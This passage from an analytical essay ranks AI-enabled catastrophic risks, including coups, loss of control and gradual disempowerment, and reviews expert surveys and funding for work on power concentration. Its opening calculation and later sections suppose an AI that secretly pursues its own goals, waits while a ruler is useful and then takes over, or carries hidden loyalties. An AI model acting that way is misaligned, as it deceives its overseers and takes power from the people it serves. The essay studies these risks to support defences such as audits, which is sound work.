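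An illustrative calculation shows how much the test of loyalty could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. Under normal oversight, people discover and correct three-quarters of such cases, so the chance of a takeover is 5%. In a coup, nobody checks, and an AI with its own goals always takes over eventually, so the chance is 20%. Half the time it takes over immediately, and half the time it waits while the new ruler is still useful. If the ruler is still in charge after the coup, the chance that his AI is waiting to replace him falls to 11%, still more than twice the risk under normal oversight.

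If oversight were weaker and people would have caught only a quarter of the cases, the risk without a coup would be 15%. That is higher than the 11% after a coup that seemed to succeed, but lower than the 20% when the plot began. A coup could reduce the risk overall only if it also stopped a race that would have produced more dangerous systems. A coup would be unlikely to stop an international race, and a ruler who relied on AI to stay in power could not safely switch it off for repairs.

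A coup therefore probably makes an AI takeover more likely. Many precautions work against both. For example, an auditor who can inspect a model's training data and internal workings can look for a hidden goal without knowing whether a person put it there.

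## How this pathway compares with other catastrophic risks

Unlike nuclear war or an AI takeover, pandemics have already killed people on a catastrophic scale. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, says in its guide *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, well above the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. AI has not yet caused an institutional failure anywhere near that scale. The case for treating such failures as a comparable threat depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be and whether anyone could undo them.

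### Seven mechanisms and four other threats

The ratings below are rough judgements for this century. "Alone" means without a second disaster.

| Threat | Likelihood of a catastrophe | Worst plausible harm | Speed | Can people reverse it? | Evidence | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded and automated offices | Very low alone | Makes another disaster worse | Years | Usually | Good on delays and errors, none on catastrophe | Fairly easy |
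| Cyberattacks on public services | Very low alone | Millions of deaths if power or water failed for months | Hours to months | Usually | Strong on AI's hacking ability, weak on mass harm | Moderate |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unknown | Permanent loss of human influence | Years to decades | Less and less over time | Mostly theory | Hard |
| Election manipulation | Very low alone | Helps a leader to dismantle checks on power | Weeks to years | Usually | Strong on persuasion, weak on election results | Fairly easy to protect the count |
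| AI-enabled coup | Very low with today's AI, unknown later | Permanent global tyranny | Days to take one country | Perhaps not | Small experiments and theory | Moderate now, hard once armies automate |
| AI advice in a crisis | Low | Nuclear war | Minutes to days | Not the deaths | Simulations | Moderate |
| Nuclear forces that look vulnerable | Low | Nuclear war | Years to develop, minutes to strike | Not the deaths | Theory and Cold War history | Hard between rivals |
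| Loss of control of AI | Disputed | Human extinction | Disputed | Probably not | Tests and small incidents | Hard |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Low but probably rising | Death of most people | Weeks to months | Not the deaths | Tests of models, few trials with people | Moderate |
| Nuclear war without AI | Low | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Minutes to days | Not the deaths | False alarms and near misses | Hard between rivals |
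| Pandemic without AI | High | Over 100 million deaths | Months | Not the deaths | Strong historical record | Moderate |

AI-driven election manipulation is a more immediate risk than nuclear escalation, but its damage is easier to reverse. Campaigns already use AI to persuade voters, and a country can vote again after a bad election. Harm from AI advice in a nuclear crisis is still hypothetical, but one mistake could kill millions of people within hours.

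Only gradual disempowerment and an AI-enabled coup could be as permanent as a loss of control. If most people survive a war or a pandemic, they can rebuild. A tyranny with AI soldiers might leave people with no means of recovering. An engineered pandemic could kill more people immediately than any of the seven mechanisms, since 80,000 Hours thinks one could kill over 90% of the population.

Pandemics are also easier to prevent than their severity suggests. Health agencies can check waste water for unfamiliar genetic material and stockpile protective equipment, and these measures work whether the disease is natural or designed with AI. They also don't depend on trust between rivals, as limits on military AI mostly do. A government can, however, improve its own warning systems without an agreement with its rivals.

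### What surveys and forecasts measure

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

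AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled from 5%, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move it that far. The mean rose by only about two points. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who published at leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

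The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every occupation, researchers gave an even chance by 2098.

The extinction question also combines very different outcomes. One researcher might answer 10% because of gradual disempowerment, and another because of an AI that kills everyone. It is unclear whether permanent rule by a human dictator would count, since a human would still be in control. In 2023 AI Impacts asked separately about authoritarian control and misinformation, and more than half of researchers thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. But it did not ask how likely either was to cause a catastrophe.

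The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared AI with other threats. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists in each threat and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. These were the median answers:

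| Cause | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered diseases | 3% | 0.8% |

The specialists ranked AI as a greater risk than nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters did the opposite. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. For example, they gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. This does not show that they also underestimated the danger. It is also unclear how the tournament would classify some disasters, because a nuclear war that began with bad AI advice could count under either AI or nuclear weapons.

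*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the mechanisms. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

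| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

These figures look alarming partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes not only more than a million deaths but also losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005 with about $125 billion in damage. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not the chance of a coup or a permanent tyranny. The ranking of the risks is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlaps heavily with the interval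 for weapons and cyberattacks.

As the second column shows, the experts thought practical measures would cut the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller European survey, conducted in April and May 2024. It asked 22 policymakers, academics and other specialists to choose up to three AI risks that were most prominent for democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, more than any other risk, while ten chose disinformation and related problems and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Only two respondents worked in industry, and the question left out presidents and generals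 who might use AI to seize power. Respondents rated strong global governance of AI by 2030 as very desirable, at 4.4 out of 5 on average, but rated its likelihood at only 2.9.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects, which included concentrated power, economic disruption and weakened institutions. Fewer chose AI with goals of its own. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54% of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. That figure does not measure how large an increase they expected.

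None of these surveys or forecasts separately estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by weakening institutions. Combining their results can't produce that estimate either, because they define catastrophe differently, cover different periods and group the causes in different ways.

### How research organisations rank the risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes risks without ranking them. It lists cyberattacks and the manipulation of opinion under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its third category, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including automation bias and the loss of skills. The report has no separate chapter on coups or nuclear stability, so it is more useful for finding evidence on individual mechanisms than for judging their combined importance.

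80,000 Hours ranks loss of control first among the world's problems, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, though it calls them nearly tied. Great-power conflict comes next, and gradual disempowerment is listed separately among its emerging priorities. The seven mechanisms are therefore spread across several entries, and some, such as overloaded government offices, have no entry of their own.

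80,000 Hours ranks problems by where extra work would do the most good, which depends on their scale, neglectedness and solvability. A risk can therefore rank highly without being likely. Its article *Extreme power concentration* gives that problem the highest priority but says it is too early to tell how solvable it is.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought consider AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to an AI takeover. They argue that an AI could seize power in similar ways whether it was pursuing its own goals or a human's. Davidson also argues that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would still be worth working on because it is neglected.

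Comparing AI-enabled coups with a takeover by AI itself is reasonable, because anyone who thinks AI could overpower a state should also worry about who gives it orders. The motive is better established for coups, since many people have tried to seize power but nobody has shown that an advanced AI system would. But similar methods do not make the two equally likely, or equally bad, since a human ruler might keep some concern for other people. 80,000 Hours offers only limited independent support for Forethought's view, because William MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and established Forethought.

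### Three views of AI

Much of the disagreement about how to rank these risks comes from disagreement about AI itself. FAS describes three views of AI and the risks each emphasises. The last column applies these views to the seven mechanisms.

| View | Main risks according to FAS | Mechanisms that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a mirage that people have overhyped | Premature use, fraud, wasted investment, distracted policymakers | Offices that rely on AI that does not work, and rivals that exaggerated claims frighten |
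| AI is a normal technology | Uneven adoption, fragile systems, automation bias, dangerous abilities in more hands | Office failures, cyberattacks, election manipulation and military advice |
| AI could become an autonomous power | Power concentration and loss of control | Coups, gradual disempowerment and threats to nuclear forces |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for the second view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to redesign production around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are costly. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little damage unless people let it control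 something important, and that people can limit that control with audits, monitoring and restricted access.

Some researchers argue that inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and democratic decline deserve more attention than an AI takeover. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. They want societies to become more resilient instead.

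The pace of adoption is disputed. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that new technology spreads slowly but says that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did in nearly every way. He gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of office-type jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

Slow adoption, which the normal-technology view predicts, would protect people most from gradual disempowerment and least from cyberattacks. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace workers across the economy, which would take a long time if companies adopted AI slowly. A coup requires automation in only one country's armed forces, and a cyberattack requires only one capable attacker.

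Experts have not settled on one view. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes FRI's continuing survey of experts, reports that the average panellist gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. A commenter argues that this summary misreports the answers, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Bad military advice from AI would be dangerous under all three views, because an officer can trust a system whether it is overhyped, ordinary or extremely capable.

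### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Institutional failure often causes harm through another threat, so adding it to a list of pandemics and wars can count the same deaths twice. Suppose that 35 out of 1,000 equally likely futures each contain one catastrophe:

| Catastrophe | Number of futures | Futures in which working institutions would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 20 | 8 |
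| Nuclear war | 10 | 3 |
| Permanent tyranny | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 16 |

The total risk is 3.5%, or 35 out of 1,000 futures. Adding institutional failure as a fourth catastrophe would raise the total to 51 futures, or 5.1%, but would count 16 futures twice. AI would probably cause the institutional failure in fewer than those 16, because institutions also fail for other reasons.

The benefits of prevention overlap as well. In this example, stopping every dangerous disease would prevent 20 catastrophes and keeping institutions working would prevent 16. Doing both would prevent 28 rather than 36, because either measure alone would prevent the same 8 pandemics. A government that had already eliminated the risk of pandemics would therefore prevent only 8 more catastrophes by keeping institutions working.

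The 272-expert study has the same problem, because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding the 24 estimates together.

### Is the category too broad to rank?

Chin calls how researchers group catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective". This pathway, for example, includes both a fake news bulletin in Ireland and a satellite that tracks Chinese missile launchers, which have little in common except that both involve AI and an institution. A group this broad can rise in a ranking just because someone adds more risks to it.

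Even power concentration may be too broad a category. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post by the 80,000 Hours profile's author, reports that some people mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power, while others fear economic forces. The first group disagrees about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the greater danger. The author does not present the profile as a consensus view.

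But most catastrophic risks are broad categories. "Pandemic" covers a virus from a bat, a laboratory leak and a terrorist attack, and the word is still useful because vaccines and hospitals help against all three. The seven mechanisms share fewer remedies. Paper ballots don't protect submarines, for example, though officials who can test AI systems for themselves would help tax offices, election authorities and armies. FAS treats government expertise as the foundation for its five more specific groups of policy recommendations.

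The broad category can therefore help a government decide what skills its staff need, but it should not be ranked as a single threat. It makes more sense to compare an AI-enabled coup with a loss of control, and to ask how much AI adds to the existing risk of nuclear war.

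## How neglected the problem is

A problem is neglected if people are doing little useful work on it relative to its size. Further work on a neglected problem tends to do more good, because the first people in a field can usually take the most important and easiest tasks. 80,000 Hours argues, for example, that engineered pandemics are more neglected than climate change, which receives over 10 times as much investment even though a pandemic could be more destructive.

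A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of the work on a problem achieves about the same amount of progress. The value of one more person is then roughly proportional to:

Size of the problem × progress from doubling the work / number of people already working on it

If 40 people work on one problem and 1,000 work on another that is otherwise identical, an extra person achieves about 25 times as much on the first. But it is often unclear who counts as working on a problem, especially one as broad as AI weakening institutions.

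### What governments already spend

If all work on security and the rule of law counts, the problem is not neglected. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $30.0 billion for fiscal year 2026 for its agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, which had $24.1 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* covers $152.3 billion that Congress provided in one law, separate from the department's annual budget. The US federal courts cost more than $8 billion a year.

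Total spending is a poor measure of how much useful work is going on, because only a small part of this money pays for work on the seven mechanisms, and some of it may make them worse. For example, the same law gave the Pentagon roughly $25 billion for missile defence, which could make a rival more afraid of a first strike.

### Counting people

At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours says in its article on extreme power concentration that it knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce the risk that AI will cause it, and that even fewer do so full time. The article's author, Rose Hadshar, knows the field well, having co-written Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. But this count can miss people outside her circle, such as a constitutional lawyer in Brazil who studies how a president might use AI under emergency powers. It also leaves out most work on cyberattacks,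 elections and nuclear weapons.

80,000 Hours estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control means containing systems that might not. Estimated staff numbers at 113 AI safety organisations add up to about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, but only about 600 of these were technical, and the rest were in policy, governance and advocacy. The total leaves out many academics and Chinese research groups, and it may include people at institutes with a broader focus who mostly work on something else.

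In her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She bases this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, so it is not directly comparable with the other counts.

AI safety research grew from 0.3% of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, counting only the two conferences held by mid-year. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted since 2019, only 26 were mainly about policy and governance. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts. Policy researchers also tend to publish elsewhere, but the growth in technical research still seems to have done little to address most of the seven mechanisms.

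Nobody appears to have published a newer count of people working on AI-enabled power concentration, but grants give some idea of how the field has changed.

### Counting grants

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a round of up to $4 million that opened in 2024 and funded 13 projects. They include reporting on AI companies' lobbying, better safeguards for downloadable models and a system for paying publishers when AI uses their data. These may be worthwhile, but most would do little to stop a general or a president from seizing power. A project to forecast how power could become permanently locked in and a review of surveillance laws and emergency powers address that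 problem much more directly.

With a broader definition, there was already more public money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that since 2024 the fund has had separate reviewers for applications about freedom and fairness, including the danger that AI makes it easier to control people. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down its 2025 recommendations by what the applications targeted:

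| Target of the application | Funding recommended |
|---|---|
| Freedom only | $1.11 million |
| Fairness only | $3.6 million |
| Both | $10.71 million |
| Neither | $18.91 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million, $12 million or $15 million in one year for work related to power concentration, depending on which grants one counts. Even the smallest figure may include projects with little connection to extreme outcomes. For 2026, the fund set aside another $2 million to $4 million for its Freedom Track, where it asks applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority.

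The biggest change in 2026 may be Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July. It covered twelve areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year but did not announce a total budget in the request. If it made ten grants averaging $1 million a year, and each researcher cost $200,000 a year, it could pay for 50 people and perhaps double the field. The 2025 estimate of a few dozen people could soon be out of date.

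Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* also offered funding and advice to newcomers, including people without obvious expertise, until February 2026. But that same month, Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* for related work on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which might help officials and voters judge what is happening. The funder then said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

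These sums are small compared with other spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have committed £27 million to alignment research through one programme, which has awarded its first 60 grants. The institute's own budget was about £66 million a year as of 2025, some of which pays for tests of hacking and persuasion. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists civil-society projects on AI, such as $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology to defend civil liberties. As before, it is unclear whether such a grant should count as work to reduce the risk of a permanent tyranny.

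### Which mechanisms have a profession behind them

The seven mechanisms differ greatly in how many people already work on them.

| Mechanism | Who already works on it | What gets much less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded and automated offices | Auditors, ombudsmen, public-administration researchers | Whether officials lose skills over many years of using AI |
| Cyberattacks | Security companies and national cyber agencies | AI-assisted attacks on many governments at once |
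| Gradual disempowerment | Labour economists and tax experts | States that no longer need their citizens |
| Election manipulation | Election officials, courts, observers, fact-checkers | Lasting effects of AI on trust in results |
| AI-enabled coup | Scholars of coups, constitutional lawyers | Hidden loyalties and armies with few soldiers |
| AI advice in a crisis | Officers, wargamers, experts on decision-making | How leaders treat AI advice under pressure |
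| Nuclear forces that look vulnerable | Nuclear strategists and engineers | What happens if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt |

Hidden loyalties and states that no longer need their citizens are probably the most neglected subjects in the table. No established profession focuses mainly on either, and both involve AI systems that do not exist yet. Cyber defence and nuclear strategy, by contrast, have career paths, large budgets and decades of accumulated knowledge.

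An established profession can still lose people. The US cyber defence agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and cut back its support for local election officials. So a mechanism that seemed to have enough people working on it two years ago may need more help now.

The new grants mostly go to the less crowded subjects. In its section on autonomous weapons, Longview asks for work on power concentration instead of crisis escalation, and its call for proposals excludes those aimed at influencing elections. This sensibly avoids duplicating existing work, but someone who wants to test how officers use AI advice would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

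### Gaps between professions

Problems can also go unsolved because each group of experts knows only part of what is needed. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI experts best understand the emerging technology but are not experts on nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts are "not necessarily entirely on top of the frontier of AI breakthroughs". For example, settling the dispute over whether AI could expose missile submarines requires knowing how light and sound travel through seawater, how navies use decoys, and how quickly AI could make sensors cheaper.

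Expertise on coups is similarly divided. A computer scientist may be able to find a hidden loyalty in a model without knowing which officers' cooperation would decide whether a coup succeeded, while a scholar of coups knows why soldiers hesitate but may not know how an AI adviser could mislead all of them at once. Governments could bring such experts together in exercises where one team plans a coup or a first strike and the other tries to stop it.

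Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that specialists in power concentration often work on measures that address only one of three threats, without knowing which matters most: deliberate seizures of power, gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse. She suggests that making public who uses which AI abilities, and how much computing power they have, could help against all three.

She also found surprisingly little analysis of how AI could destroy people's ability to understand events and organise. She thinks this damage might become irreversible early, since people who cannot tell what is happening are unlikely to stop other threats. Persuasion has been studied extensively, but the main experiments measure whether one conversation changes one person's opinion. They provide little evidence about whether a whole society could still recognise that a small group was taking control.

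### Does neglect make it a priority?

Neglect makes a problem more promising only if extra work would help. The table compares an extra person working on power concentration with one working on alignment and control. It uses the rule of thumb above and assumes that both problems are equally large and that 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

| People already working on power concentration | Doubling that work helps as much as doubling alignment work | Doubling that work helps a quarter as much |
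|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 times as valuable | 6 times as valuable |
| 400 | 2.5 times as valuable | 0.6 times as valuable |

The count of 400 could be widened to include lawyers, journalists and officials whose ordinary work also makes a coup harder. If they are counted and the work is less effective, power concentration becomes the worse choice, even though fewer people work on it. The case for prioritizing it therefore depends on how much general work helps and whether newcomers would have useful things to do.

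Work that is not specific to AI helps in some cases. An independent court can resist a president with or without AI, and a paper ballot protects against both old and new kinds of fraud. Funders disagree about how much weight to give such work. The Future of Life Institute did not want projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms", while Longview accepts general defences, though it warns that AI may put them under extraordinary pressure. Longview's approach seems better, but some defences rely on officials or soldiers whom AI could replace. A law that lets soldiers refuse illegal orders, for example, would do nothing if AI replaced the soldiers, so applicants would need to explain how their defence would still work in that case.

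It is harder to tell whether there is enough useful work to do. 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows what works, because so few people have tried anything, and that the economic forces behind power concentration may be too strong to change. A commenter from Coefficient Giving on Hadshar's post expects "rough going for the first 50 people", who will have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. If so, the rule of thumb could be wrong for a very small field, because the first few people might achieve much less than those who join later.

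80,000 Hours replies that some tasks already look manageable, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties and protecting AI companies against tampering. The auditing experiments partly support this, since auditors who could inspect the training data did better than those who could only talk to the model. There is much less evidence of manageable tasks for preventing gradual disempowerment. Funders could learn more by publishing their grants' results, including failures.

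Most of the people who call the field neglected fund it or work in it. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, for instance, a Longview programme officer invites applications and describes the problem as possibly one of the most important and neglected in the world. The claim may still be right, but an outside count of people and projects would be more convincing.

Publicity could also do harm. A detailed plan for an AI-enabled coup might teach an ambitious official something, and leaders who think their rivals are planning to seize power may try to seize it first. Efforts to prevent one kind of coup can also make another easier. Longview notes that even a registry for detecting tampered models could become a tool for state control over AI training.

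80,000 Hours recommends less hostile language and more work on audits and transparency, which would be harder for power-seekers to exploit than detailed descriptions of how to take over. But defenders need some of those descriptions to know what to defend against, and Longview's call includes research on threat models. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general weakness and its remedy, but share detailed attack plans only with people who can fix the problem. Would-be dictators already know they need obedient soldiers, so warning armies against giving one person control of their AI reveals very little.

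Because of these dangers, 80,000 Hours thinks most people should for now keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. Many of the people best placed to help, such as the officials who buy military AI systems and the engineers who train the models, already have other jobs, so a count of people working on power concentration would not include them.
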